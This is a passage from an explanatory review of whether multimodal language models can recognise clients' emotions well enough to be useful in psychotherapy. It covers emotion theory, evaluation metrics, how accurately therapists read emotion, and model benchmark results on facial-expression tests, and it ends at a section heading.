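# Can multimodal language models read emotion well enough for psychotherapy?

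## What reading emotion involves in therapy and how the models attempt it

Multimodal language models accept images, video or sound as well as text and reply in ordinary language. Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen-Omni are two current families. Researchers have begun to try such models in mental health care. *Generative multimodal large language models in mental health care* (Teles, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025) reviews that early work and reports that therapists and student clients were interested in real-time emotion recognition, though both groups worried about privacy and emotional depth. "Emotion recognition" covers several tasks, and a model can be good at one and poor at another.

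In a hypothetical session, a client talks quickly, and with some humour, about her job for ten minutes. The therapist then asks how she has been since a difficult phone call with her father. The client pauses, looks down and says "I'm fine" in a flat voice.

When a client's voice goes flat, the therapist might try to name the emotion, which could be sadness, shame, or plain tiredness. Rating its intensity is a separate judgement, since mild disappointment and despair can both sound flat. The change from ten minutes ago also matters, because some people always talk in a flat voice and this client does not. Her words also disagree with her voice. A single photograph is enough to guess the emotion's name, but noticing the change requires remembering how she sounded earlier, and noticing the disagreement requires both her words and the sound of her voice.

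*CBT-Audio* (Hu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two words to show what a transcript loses. It tests audio language models, which take recorded speech directly, on recordings of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), and points out that therapists train to attend to mismatches between words and delivery. *Exploring Conversational and Physiological Aspects of Psychotherapy Talk* notes that humour and sarcasm depend on such mismatches, and that trouble is more likely when nobody marks the conflict. Alarming words can also come in a light tone. In *It's so scary, and you're so alone with it*, an interview study of clinicians in primary care, a physician recalls not trusting a patient's joke, "My toe hurts so bad I could kill myself."

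### What therapists do with a reading

What the therapist does next depends on what the flat voice means. *Psychological Therapy in the Age of Large Language Models* (Cross, Titov and colleagues, 2026), which is based on clinical experience and theory rather than a trial, describes continual decisions about pace, such as when to deepen the feeling, slow down, switch from empathy to structure, or leave a silence unbroken. The therapist slows down if the client with the difficult father is close to overwhelmed, but may stay with the subject if she is avoiding it. The problem is more acute in exposure therapy, in which a client deliberately faces something she fears. The exercise is meant to cause some distress, but too much defeats its purpose, so the therapist has to judge the client's distress as it happens.

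The flat answer might also have nothing to do with her father, and perhaps she is reacting to something clumsy the therapist said five minutes ago. Psychotherapists call a strain in the working relationship a rupture. *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training* (Boswell, Constantino and colleagues, 2024) divides ruptures into withdrawal and confrontation, and teaches the response as an if-then rule: if the client shows signs of a rupture, the therapist should leave the planned exercise for a while, invite her to talk about the problem and accept some of the blame. Withdrawal is easy to miss, and by the time a rupture is obvious, it is harder to repair. Cross and colleagues list the signs of withdrawal as a client becoming more polite, more compliant or "emotionally flatter", and *Using Interpersonal Dimensions of Personality and Personality Pathology* adds that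 some patients hide their dissatisfaction to please the therapist.

Clinicians would also like to use the face and voice to assess suicide risk, because a patient's denial can be very weak evidence of safety. *Using Automated Coding of Nonverbal Behavior During a Suicide Assessment* (Gratch, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that many patients who die by suicide deny suicidal thoughts in their last conversation with a mental health provider.

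So one flat sentence could point to grief, avoidance, a damaged relationship or concealed danger, and the label "sadness" does not distinguish them. A therapist can ask the client which it is, but most tests don't let a model do so. In *Therapists’ experiences with non-verbal communication in videopsychotherapy*, Holzhaus, Meyer-Keirath and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve therapists in Germany, one of whom said, "When someone is sad, I usually notice it nonverbally and address it." The interviewees advised asking a clarifying question when unsure. In practice, then, a therapist's reading is a hypothesis that the client's next answer tests. *The unbearable lightness of laughting*, a study of smiles and laughter in psychotherapy training, defines nonverbal competence as including both perceiving an expression and using it to guide what the therapist does. Most tests of models measure only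 whether the model perceives the expression.

### Perceived emotion, felt emotion and the labels for both

Perceived emotion is what observers attribute to a person, while felt emotion is what the person experiences, which researchers usually know only from self-report. If five psychologists watch a client on a call and all write down "sad", they have established the perceived emotion, but the client may feel relieved that the call is over, or may not feel much at all.

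Most research measures perceived rather than felt emotion. Schuller, Mallol-Ragolta and colleagues (2026) explain in *Affective computing has changed* that the field moved away from self-assessment because it was too subjective. This means researchers need several people to label each clip. Many have also used actors because recordings of private emotional moments are hard to obtain, but actors' displays are less subtle than real ones. The labels in *CBT-Audio* also record how much distress speakers appear to express, and the speakers are actors, trainees or clinicians playing patients. Psychologists have long disputed how far a face or voice reveals felt emotion at all.

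Researchers also have to choose how to describe emotions. The most common way is a short list of categories, usually the psychologist Paul Ekman's six (fear, anger, happiness, sadness, disgust and surprise) plus "neutral". Categories are easy to score but crude. Irritation and rage are both labelled "anger", and shame, which comes up often in therapy, is not on the list. The main alternative rates an emotion on two scales: valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from calm to activated. Our client would score as somewhat unpleasant and low in arousal. That describes flatness better than "neutral" does, but fear and anger get similar scores because both are unpleasant and highly activated, and a therapist would respond to them quite differently. Hu and colleagues use a third format, a single scale of distress from 1 (calm and at ease) to 5 (overwhelmed), which measures something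 clinicians care about but does not name the emotion.

### From camera and microphone to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words. To handle a face or a voice, the system has to convert it into a form that can go in the same sequence as the text. In the design Teles and colleagues describe, an encoder converts the picture or sound into lists of numbers, a connector translates those lists into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model processes everything together.

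Most frames in a video never reach the encoder. According to Google's developer guide *Video understanding*, Gemini samples one frame per second by default, which may lose detail in fast action. At that rate, an expression that lasts half a second has an even chance of falling between two frames. Developers can raise the rate. Research tests often use a fixed number of frames instead. *When Models Disagree with the Majority* (2026) gives its models sixteen equally spaced frames from each short clip, without sound or captions.

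Each sampled frame becomes 66 tokens at Gemini's low resolution or 258 at the higher one, and those tokens cover the background as well as the face. At one frame per second, a fifty-minute session produces 3,000 frames. With sound, that is roughly 300,000 tokens at low resolution, which fits within the million-token limit of the larger Gemini models. Some newer Gemini models also offer an "agentic" mode, in which the model chooses which stretches of picture, sound or transcript to load. This saves a great deal of computing on long recordings, but a model that chooses from the transcript could easily miss emotion that the words don't show, such as when someone says "I'm fine" while looking or sounding upset.

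Sound goes through a separate encoder, and Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes the steps. The system first converts the recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has in each of 128 frequency bands, measured over 25-millisecond windows. The audio encoder then compresses this until each token covers about 160 milliseconds. If "I'm fine" takes 0.8 seconds to say, it becomes about five tokens. Each token is a long list of numbers that can hold information about vocal tone (pitch, pace, loudness, voice quality) as well as the words.

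Whether a model preserves tone of voice depends on its training. The Qwen team trained its encoder on 40 million hours of audio paired with transcripts from a speech-recognition model. This rewards getting the words right but does not directly reward preserving the flatness of a voice, although later stages of training may do so. An earlier model, SALMONN, addressed this with two encoders, one for the words and one for other vocal cues. Hu and colleagues tested ten audio language models, and only three had documentation that mentioned emotion-recognition data in their training.

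The Qwen system then interleaves the picture and sound tokens in order of time and inserts timestamps, written as text in seconds, so that the model can match a face to the words spoken with it. The user's question goes into the same sequence. The language model answers one token at a time, as it would for any other question, and can give a single word, a number from 1 to 5 or a paragraph about the client's mood. Although the sequence records when each frame occurred, *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) found that several models scored about the same with the frames shuffled.

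Not every leading model accepts all of this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists text and images as inputs and marks audio and video as unsupported, so a developer who wanted that model to follow a session would have to supply still frames and a transcript, which would leave out the flat voice. Systems that take text and images or video frames, but no sound, are called vision-language models. Other systems are pipelines built around a text-only model. Teles and colleagues describe one that turns cues from the client's face into a written description and passes it to a language model, which composes the reply. If the description is just "neutral expression", the language model cannot recover whatever the first stage missed.

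A specialist classifier is a smaller, simpler model trained only to label emotion in faces or voices. The one in *Predicting Human Disagreement for Calibrated Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) adds small trained parts to an existing video encoder, which is left unchanged. It processes each clip in four ways (spread across the whole clip, the first half, the second half and the moments around the peak) and outputs a probability for each of seven expressions, which do not include shame. It cannot take into account that the client has just been asked about her father. But it always gives an answer in the same form, with a probability attached, which a general model sometimes fails to do. In *When Models Disagree with the Majority*, one vision-language model returned no prediction for seven of about 11,700 clips, and the researchers counted those as errors.

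Researchers usually test general models zero-shot, without training or worked examples for the task. They can also fine-tune the models by training them further on labelled examples, which makes them somewhat more specialised. A fine-tuned model's score is a weaker guide to how an off-the-shelf model would perform for a therapist.

### How the tests keep score

Every test scores the model's answer against a reference label, the answer counted as correct. This label usually comes from a vote. DFEW, a widely used collection of short film clips, has ten human votes for each clip. If six people vote for "sad" and four for "neutral", a majority rule makes the label "sad", and a model that answers "neutral" is marked wrong even though four people agree with it.

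The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of answers that match the label. It can mislead badly when one emotion is much more common than the others. If 90 of 100 clips are neutral and 10 show fear, a model that always answers "neutral" is 90% accurate but never detects fear. Average recall per class, which papers often call "unweighted average recall", is the share of correct answers for each emotion, averaged across emotions. The model in this example gets 100% of the neutral clips right and 0% of the fearful ones, so its average recall is 50%, the same as expected from random guessing between two options.

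Real collections are at least as lopsided. *Text-guided Weakly Supervised Framework for Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition* (2025) reports that fear makes up 8.14% of the clips in DFEW and disgust 1.22%. A model that always gives the same answer has a recall of about 14% when averaged over the seven emotions.

Average recall can be high even when a model raises many false alarms. A second model might catch 8 of the 10 fearful clips but also call 18 of the neutral ones fearful. Its accuracy and average recall would both be 80%, so it would have lower accuracy than the useless model but much better average recall. Yet 18 of its 26 reports of fear would be wrong, and a therapist who got those alerts during a session would soon stop looking at them.

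Rating scales need different measures, because rating a 5 as a 4 is a smaller mistake than rating it as a 1. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the model's rating and the reference label, in scale points. It doesn't show whether the ratings are too high or too low, which matters in therapy because underestimating distress has different consequences from overestimating it. It also doesn't distinguish many small errors from a few large ones: an error of 0.5 could mean that half the ratings are off by one point, or that one in eight is off by four. Some papers therefore also report the share of ratings within one point of the label, which is a generous standard on a five-point scale.

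Weighted kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. The common version penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four points costs sixteen times as much as a gap of one:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{total penalty observed}}{\text{total penalty expected by chance}}$$

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same overall mix of high and low ratings but assigned them independently of the other. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and negative values are worse than chance.

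Kappa detects a kind of failure that the other two measures can miss. Suppose 60 of 100 client statements have a distress label of 3, 20 have a 2 and 20 have a 4. A model that always answers 3 has a mean absolute error of only 0.4, and every rating is within a point of the label. But its weighted kappa is 0, because its ratings don't distinguish statements that show more distress from those that show less.

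### What "well enough" could mean

One standard is to match a human observer. This is the easiest standard to test, and most published results relate to it. It is also less demanding than it sounds, because observers disagree. When five experts rated distress in part of the *CBT-Audio* collection, their average pairwise weighted kappa was 0.441. A model that agrees with each expert about as well as the experts agree with one another has arguably reached human level on that task, but it could still share their mistakes about what a client feels.

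A different standard is whether the model's reading matches the client's own report of how she felt, ideally given soon after the moment in question. A model that matched these reports better than human observers do would give the therapist new information. But self-reports can be wrong or incomplete. In the extreme case, patients deny suicidal thoughts shortly before their deaths. Many people in ordinary sessions also can't readily name what they feel. When the model and the client disagree, the model is probably wrong more often, but a test based on self-report can't identify the cases where the model is right.

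For a clinic, the most important test of an emotion reading is whether it improves care. Boswell and colleagues cite convincing evidence that patients improve more when therapists regularly receive the results of standardised progress measures, with larger gains for patients who were not on track. Those measures differ greatly from a model's guess about a face, so the finding makes it plausible that a model's readings would help but doesn't show that they do. An accurate reading may not help if the therapist has already noticed the emotion or responds to the reading badly, while a rough one might help if it prompts her to ask one more question after a client says "I'm fine". To find out whether the readings improve care, researchers would have to give them to some therapists and withhold them from others, then compare how the clients fare.

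## What faces and voices reveal, and how well therapists read them

A face or voice can reveal a feeling only if the feeling changes it in some regular way. Psychologists disagree about how regular these changes are. The less regular they are, the less any observer, human or machine, can learn from a client's face or voice.

### The dispute over faces

The older position, basic emotion theory, comes from Paul Ekman. In 1964 Ekman took photographs of posed faces to the highlands of New Guinea, read villagers short stories and asked which of three faces fitted each one. *Mapping the passions* (Cowen, 2019) reports that they chose the expected face 80% to 90% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Ekman and his successors concluded that a few emotions evolved with their own facial signals, which people everywhere make and recognise. Anger, for example, furrows the brow, widens the eyes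 and tightens the lips.

The theory doesn't require every angry person to look like that. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* lists the reasons the theory's supporters give for exceptions: social rules about what to show, efforts to control the emotion, cultural "accents", differences in facial muscles and measurement error. On this view, a client who says "I'm fine" in a flat voice may be holding back an expression that would otherwise appear.

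Constructionists think "anger" is a loose category of experiences, and that how someone expresses it depends on the situation, the people they are with and the state of their body. A man might scowl at his brother, smile tightly at his boss and cry in his car, all in anger. On this view, none of the three masks a truer expression of anger.

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) asked whether anyone can infer an emotion from a face, regardless of which theory of emotion is right. They argued that an inference from a scowl to anger has to pass four tests. Angry people should usually scowl (reliability), and people who are not angry should rarely scowl (specificity). Both should hold across studies, settings and cultures (generalisability), and the people in the studies should really have been angry (validity). Almost nobody tests validity, because no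 independent measure of anger exists. Blood pressure, for instance, can rise, fall or stay the same when people are angry.

Specificity is easy to overlook, but it matters a great deal when an emotion is uncommon. Imagine 1,000 moments of therapy, in 100 of which the client is sad. She frowns in 20 of the sad moments, and also in 45 of the other 900, because she is tired or concentrating. The chance that a given frown means sadness is then

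$$P(\text{sad} \mid \text{frown}) = \frac{20}{20 + 45} \approx 0.31$$

If she frowned in only 9 of the other 900 moments, the chance that a frown meant sadness would be 69%, even though her chance of frowning when sad hasn't changed. Barrett and colleagues could not estimate this figure from real data, because most published studies don't report how often the expression appears without the emotion.

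There is better evidence on how reliably an emotion produces its predicted expression. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, combined the results of studies that provoked one of Ekman's six emotions and recorded what people's faces did. The full predicted expression accompanied the emotion at an average rate of .13, or about one time in eight. Including partial expressions raised the rate to .23. They also found an average correlation of .30 between how strongly people said they felt an emotion and how strongly they showed the predicted face. Disgust had the strongest link to its expression and surprise the weakest.

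Even a smile is ambiguous. Psychologists have long treated the "Duchenne" smile, which wrinkles the corners of the eyes, as a sign of real happiness. Barrett and colleagues describe two field studies of judo fighters who had just won their matches. Only 8 of 55 winners smiled this way in the first study, all while interacting with someone, and 25 of 119 did in the second. Facing an audience predicted the smile better than the fighter's reported happiness did. A therapist should probably not infer much from the smile a client gives on arrival.

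Perhaps people hide their feelings in company, as basic emotion theorists would expect. In *Spontaneous Facial Actions Map onto Emotional Experiences in a Non-social Context*, participants watched emotional films in a setting that gave them little social reason to hide them. The feelings they reported predicted only three of the twenty facial movements studied. Each film had at most 29 viewers, though, so the study could easily have missed weaker links.

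The evidence from other cultures is weaker than its reputation suggests. Ekman also asked Fore people in New Guinea to show how they would look in various emotional situations, then played the videotapes to Americans. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, a review, describes the Americans' accuracy as high. Barrett and colleagues report that 34 American students chose from six emotions, so guessing would give about 17%, and that they recognised happiness 73% of the time, sadness 68%, anger 51%, disgust 46%, surprise 27% and fear 18%. The expressions were also posed, and Barrett and colleagues found no study that measured the spontaneous expressions of people in remote societies during real emotions.

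### The replies

Supporters of basic emotion theory looked at the same averages and drew the opposite conclusion. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) points out that the association is about 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology. It also criticizes Durán and Fernández-Dols for omissions, including studies that follow the same person from one emotion to another.

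That second objection matters for therapy because a therapist sees the same client many times. Some people have more expressive faces than others, so a comparison across people can hide a fairly close link between feeling and expression within each person. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions*, a study of competitive tennis players, found a within-person correlation between felt and expressed emotion of .58 after won points and .64 after lost ones. Players rated some of the expressions themselves, which could inflate the figures. But when independent coders judged the expressions after won points, each additional unit of felt intensity nearly doubled the odds of a visible expression. Tennis players have strong feelings and little reason to hide them, so these correlations are probably higher than they would be for a guarded client.

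The first objection is correct, but a correlation of .30 is very little help in reading one client's face. Although it is good evidence that feelings and expressions are linked, the strength of the expression accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the strength of the feeling (the square of .30).

Another reply is that researchers have been testing too crude a theory. Cowen argues that six categories miss most of what people feel and show. An embarrassed smile uses nearly the same muscles as a happy one, and contempt resembles disgust, so a test with six labels would count both as the wrong emotion. People also blend emotions and react differently to the same event. Someone who has to give a speech may feel embarrassment rather than fear, so the absence of a fearful face proves nothing. Cowen estimates that neither the six categories nor the scales of valence and arousal capture more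 than 30% of the variation in the emotions people reliably report and recognise.

Cowen, Dacher Keltner and two colleagues made this case in the same journal issue as the Barrett review. According to *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of that issue, they propose more than twenty emotions, which people express with the voice and body as well as the face, in ways that vary with culture and situation. Both camps therefore reject the idea that there are six emotions, each with its own facial expression, but they disagree about whether a more detailed account would let an observer tell what someone feels.

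Cowen's argument explains some of the low figures better than others. Different reactions to the same event can't account for the correlation of .30, since that analysis used the emotions people said they felt. The main evidence for the richer map is that viewers could distinguish 28 kinds of emotion in 1,500 photographs of faces and bodies. This is evidence about perceived emotion, and *Faking It Isn't Making It* (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025) warns against treating it as evidence about felt emotion. The paper separates three questions: what expressions people produce, how accurately others infer the feeling behind them, and how others respond to the appearance regardless of the feeling. A study that asks viewers to label photographs answers the third.

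According to *Expression Authenticity*, people label expressions quite accurately but are much worse at telling genuine ones from deliberate ones. A client who smiles to hide a bad week could fool someone who scores very well on a labelling test.

### The highest accuracy an observer could reach

If the predicted expression appears, even partly, in 23% of emotional episodes, an observer who relied on that expression alone would miss the other 77%, however clearly they saw the client's face. A better camera or a larger model would not help, because the expression does not appear in those episodes. An observer who also used other movements, the voice, the words and the situation could do much better, and the theories make different predictions about such an observer.

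On the basic-emotion view, emotions can be read with high accuracy whenever they are strong and unmasked, and the same expressions signal the same emotions in everyone. Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020), in *The emotion–facial expression link*, note that the correct reading therefore doesn't depend on who is looking. A model could learn these signals from thousands of strangers and apply them to a new client in the first session. Its main problem would be people hiding their emotions, which is common in therapy.

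If the constructionists are right, no one can read emotion very accurately from a face without context, and more training on strangers' faces won't help much. Context could help a lot. *Context Reconsidered* gives the example of a close-up of a woman's face whose meaning changes when the viewer sees the full photograph, which shows Serena Williams just after she beat her sister at the 2008 US Open. A client's context includes what she has just been talking about and how she usually looks when she talks about it, so an observer would need to learn a lot about that client.

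If Cowen is right, tests with six labels understate how well an observer could do, and finer categories and more channels should help. These limits all apply to judging what a person feels. A model can easily exceed them on a test whose reference labels come from observers or from actors' instructions, because it only has to recognise what the expression looks like. Accuracy on that sort of test is limited instead by how far the observers agree with one another.

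### Voices

Reading emotion from the voice poses a similar problem, with less evidence to settle it. Cowen reports that listeners could distinguish 24 kinds of emotion in about 2,000 vocal bursts, such as laughs, sighs and shrieks. In about 2,500 samples of speech, listeners in the United States and India recognised 12. The speech result is more relevant here because therapy consists mostly of speech.

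These studies measured what listeners recognised, so they don't show how often a sad person sounds sad. Keltner himself has written, with a colleague, that neither facial movements nor vocal cues correspond one-to-one with experiences of emotion. Speakers can also control their voices to some extent. As with the face, the theories differ on whether a sound has the same meaning for everyone or the listener has to know the speaker to interpret it.

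### How accurately therapists recognise emotion

*Trainee psychotherapists' emotion recognition accuracy during 1.5 years of psychotherapy education* (Döllinger, Letellier and colleagues, 2023) tested how well 49 trainee therapists and 105 other students at Stockholm University recognized emotions. The main test has 72 clips of actors portraying twelve emotions, which include relief, pride and irritation as well as the usual ones. A third of the clips have only sound, a third only picture, and a third both. The actors speak an invented language, so the meaning of the words can't give away the emotion.

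The score for each emotion is the share of clips showing it that a person labeled correctly, multiplied by the share of that person's uses of the label that were correct. If six clips show anger, and a trainee labels four of them correctly but answers "anger" eight times in all, the score for anger is 4/6 × 4/8, or 0.33. This stops people from gaining by overusing an answer, but it also makes the scores look low. Someone who is right two thirds of the time on both measures gets only 0.44, so these scores are not comparable with the plain accuracy figures in most tests of models.

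| Clips | Trainees at start | Students at start | Trainees 1.5 years later | Students 1.5 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Picture only | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Sound and picture | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All 72 clips | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

(The bottom row is not the average of the others, because the correction for overused answers doesn't average out that way.)

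The trainees started out somewhat better than the other students, but only on clips with sound; the two groups scored the same on silent video. Everyone did much better with sound and picture together than with either alone, which is some reason to expect a model limited to still frames to be at a disadvantage.

The trainees then spent a year and a half learning psychotherapy and treating patients under supervision, but their overall score didn't change. The students, who had no clinical training, caught up with them. More than half of the original participants had dropped out by then, and the students may have had more to gain from retaking the test. Still, the result gives no evidence that ordinary clinical training improves this skill.

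Earlier studies disagree about whether therapists read emotion better than other people. Of those Döllinger and colleagues review, two used still photographs and found practising therapists or counselling trainees no better than others. Another tested experienced therapists on a recorded therapy session with the words filtered out, and they were much more accurate than psychology students who hoped to become therapists. The therapists may have learned a skill that helps with realistic material but not with photographs of posed faces.

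Direct practice does improve emotion recognition, at least on the test. *Trainee psychotherapists' emotion recognition accuracy improves after training* (Döllinger, Högman and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial with 68 trainees. One group had three short computer sessions, a week apart, in which they labelled clips, learned at once whether they were right, and afterwards saw which emotions they tended to confuse. Their average score rose from 0.46 to 0.62 a week after the last session, while a control group that practised a memory task went from 0.45 to 0.47. A year later the trained group had fallen to 0.55 and the control group had reached 0.49. The trained group's overall advantage was no longer statistically significant, though it kept an advantage on voices.

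The training had no effect on scores in a separate test in which an actor plays a medical patient and speaks real sentences, such as one about symptoms getting worse. The practice clips and the main test clips came from the same collection of acted portrayals, although no clip appeared in both. So the trainees may have learned how those actors perform emotions more than how patients show them. The same doubt applies when researchers fine-tune and test a model on the same collection.

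Whether the skill helps clients is less certain. Döllinger and colleagues cite what they believe is the first systematic study of the question, in which therapists who recognised nonverbal emotion more accurately got better results, including more improvement in clients' main complaints. But these therapists may also have other strengths, such as patience, that explain these results. The Stockholm trial could have helped to show whether the skill itself makes the difference, but it did not follow the trainees' clients.

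In *Empathy Regulation in Clinical Science*, Nook and Zaki (2026) note that clients of more empathic therapists do better on average, but argue that more empathy is not always better. Therapists who report greater empathy tend to carry out exposure therapy less well, probably because they share the client's fear and are tempted to reassure the client and cut the exercise short. Recognizing the client's fear is a separate ability and doesn't require sharing it. A model's distress scores could therefore do harm during exposure therapy if the therapist treats every high score as a reason to stop.

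### What clients feel, and when they get worse

All those tests use actors. To find out how well therapists judge real feelings, researchers at a university clinic asked 93 clients to rate their positive and negative emotions after each session, and asked their 62 therapists to guess the ratings. They checked whether the guesses rose and fell with the client's ratings from session to session, and whether they were too high or too low overall. A therapist who always guesses one point too high could still follow the changes perfectly.

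The therapists tracked both positive and negative emotions, but tracked negative ones more accurately. They tended to overestimate how bad clients felt and underestimate how good they felt. Their own feelings also influenced their guesses. This often helped, because therapists and clients tended to feel similar things in the same session, but it would mislead a therapist who arrived in a bad mood unrelated to the client. When therapists misjudged clients' positive emotions, clients reported more symptoms before the next session. This doesn't prove that the misjudgement caused the symptoms, but it suggests that a tool that looks only for distress would miss something useful.

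Some clients are also harder to read. Lazarus, Atzil-Slonim and colleagues expected therapists to do worse with clients whose emotions fluctuate. They found that both this instability and the therapist's flexibility in making inferences predicted accuracy (*Clients' emotional instability and therapists' inferential flexibility predict therapists' session-by-session empathic accuracy*). What a therapist does with an accurate reading presumably matters too. Stolowicz-Melman, Lazarus and Atzil-Slonim point out that researchers know little about when accuracy helps (*Is Empathic Accuracy Enough?*).

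Therapists do much worse at noticing that a client is deteriorating over weeks. *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?* (Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues, 2010) used records from a large American university counselling centre, where clients filled in a symptom questionnaire before every session. It examined 70 clients whose scores had become significantly worse since their first session, along with the therapist's note from the day of the worse score. Therapists recorded that the client was worse in only 15 of the 70 notes (21%). They recorded an improvement in two and didn't mention progress in 41.

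The researchers wondered whether they had expected too much, since a therapist with a full caseload may not remember how a client seemed a month or two ago. So they looked at 41 clients who had worsened by at least 30 points from one session to the next, more than twice the change that counts as significant. The therapists' notes mentioned the decline in 13 cases (32%). Some therapists surely noticed and didn't write it down, and one researcher did all the coding, so the true rate of noticing is probably higher, though it would have to be several times higher to be reassuring.

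Therapists find it even harder to predict which clients will get worse. The website Good Medicine summarises a 2005 study of 550 clients, 40 of whom ended up worse. Their therapists predicted that three clients would deteriorate and were right about one. A statistical system that used questionnaire scores, with no information from faces, identified 36 of the 40. That figure leaves out any false alarms among the other 510 clients, but the gap is still large. A clinic that wants to catch deterioration therefore already has a cheap method, and a model that watches sessions would need to add to what the questionnaires detect.

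Hatfield and colleagues also asked 36 practising therapists how they know that a client has become worse. Seventeen mentioned the client's own report, 13 their own observation, seven missed appointments and only four a rating scale.

Recognition tests remove that possibility, and with it the chance to correct a mistake later in the session or in the following weeks. The counselling centre's records show that therapists still miss a lot, so a model doesn't need to be perfect to be useful. But a model that equals a trainee on short clips of strangers has matched only the trainee's first guesses. To compare it with the trainee's actual work, researchers would have to let both follow the same clients over many sessions, ask questions and revise their judgements.

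## Tests on photographs of faces

A photograph of an actor posing fear is about the easiest test for a model, because the expression is strong, nothing moves, and researchers know the intended answer. Multimodal models do well on such photographs, and GPT-4o has scored higher than most people at naming mental states from the eyes alone. But most published results come from models that newer ones have replaced, and changing how researchers ask the question can raise a model's score from chance to nearly expert level.

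### Posed expressions

*Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models in Identifying Human Facial Emotions* tested three models on NimStim, a set of 672 photographs in which 43 actors pose eight expressions: happy, sad, angry, fearful, disgusted, surprised, calm and neutral. Each model labelled every photograph, which gave 2,016 answers in all. eMHIC's *Can AI Read Human Emotions?*, a summary of the study by an international digital mental health network, gives the overall results:

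| Model | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.0 Experimental | 84% | 0.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74% | 0.70 |

(This kappa is the unweighted kind, which treats all wrong answers as equally bad, since the emotions have no natural order.)

GPT-4o and Gemini were about as accurate overall as people are on the same photographs. Both did better than people on surprise, and GPT-4o also did better on calm or neutral faces. The makers of all three models have since replaced them, so the figures reflect what models could do in early 2025 rather than what current products can do.

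The models had the most trouble with fear, and called between 36% and 52% of the fearful faces surprised. If a model makes this mistake with 44 of 100 fearful faces and labels 100 surprised faces correctly, then in 44 of its 144 "surprise" answers (31%), the actor was posing fear. On a test with eight expressions, this mistake lowers accuracy by only a few points, but it would matter much more in exposure therapy, where the therapist is trying to judge how frightened the client is.

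NimStim also shows only the standard expressions. Durán and Fernández-Dols found that people who feel one of the basic emotions produce its full standard expression only about one time in eight. The 86% accuracy therefore measures how often the model is right when a face shows the standard expression.

### Reading the eyes

The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test uses 36 black-and-white magazine photographs cropped to the eye region, each with four words to choose from, such as "concerned" or "panicked". Guessing would score about 9 out of 36, or 25%. *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions*, an early test of chatbots, gives the normal human score as 26 to 30 and treats anything below 22 as a sign of significant impairment. A newer multiracial version has 37 colour photographs of more varied people and uses simpler vocabulary.

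*Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (Akben, Gude and Ajjan, 2025) compared GPT-4o with public data from 17,680 people who took the original test and 9,295 who took the multiracial one. In 50 runs without solved examples, GPT-4o averaged 89% on the original test, or about 32 out of 36, while people averaged 71%. On the multiracial test, GPT-4o averaged 81% and people averaged 62%. GPT-4o scored slightly higher in another 50 runs with ten solved examples, but those examples came from the test itself, so the runs without them are a fairer comparison.

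GPT-4o also did slightly better than the best human scorers. At the 97th percentile of each group, its runs scored 94% on the original test and people scored 91%. The paper calls its top human group expert-level, but these people were chosen for their scores, not for clinical training.

A model might have memorised the original test, whose photographs and answers have circulated for more than twenty years. Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues (2024) addressed this concern in *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* by using the multiracial version, which first appeared online in April 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. GPT-4o still did better than the 400 people they tested, so memory of the answers can't explain its success.

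Strachan and colleagues then turned the photographs upside down. On the original test, people's accuracy fell by about 15%, while GPT-4o's fell by more than 50%. On the multiracial test, GPT-4o's score on inverted faces dropped below the 25% expected from guessing, while people stayed above it.

The result for upside-down faces suggests that GPT-4o's skill depends on the face looking like the ones in its training data, which were nearly all upright. In a therapy session, a client who leans out of the frame or rests her chin in her hand might cause a milder version of the same problem, but the study did not test that.

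### Errors that repeat

GPT-4o's mistakes were also more consistent than people's. When people chose a wrong word for a photograph, their choices were spread over the three wrong options, while GPT-4o tended to choose the same one on every run. This held when Strachan and colleagues compared it with groups of people selected to match its accuracy. With upright faces, GPT-4o's mistakes resembled human ones. For example, when it misread a threatening look, it chose "angry", as people do. With inverted faces, it systematically chose "scared" for that look, the mistake people were least likely to make.

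A clinician therefore gains little by asking the same model twice. Akben and colleagues tested this by drawing random groups of 5 to 90 people, taking each group's most popular answer to each question, and doing the same with groups of GPT-4o runs. On the original test, the human groups were right an estimated 99.8% of the time and the GPT-4o groups 95.9%. On the multiracial test, the figures were 96.0% and 92.4%. Individual people were much less accurate than GPT-4o, but their mistakes differed from person to person and mostly cancelled out in the vote.

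Groups made up of 90% people and 10% GPT-4o runs scored highest, at 99.9% and 97.1%, but only slightly above groups of people alone. A therapist reads a client's face without a group's help, so the comparison with individuals is more relevant to her. Knowing whether one therapist and one model together do better than either alone would be even more useful, but these group votes don't test that.

On the original test, the human crowd's most popular answer is right 99.8% of the time, so a high score means that someone is good at predicting what most people would say about a pair of eyes. The test therefore measures perceived emotion, because nobody asked the people in the magazines what they felt. Critics have also suggested that test-takers rely heavily on vocabulary and on eliminating unlikely words, both of which should suit a language model well.

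### Forty emotions on generated faces

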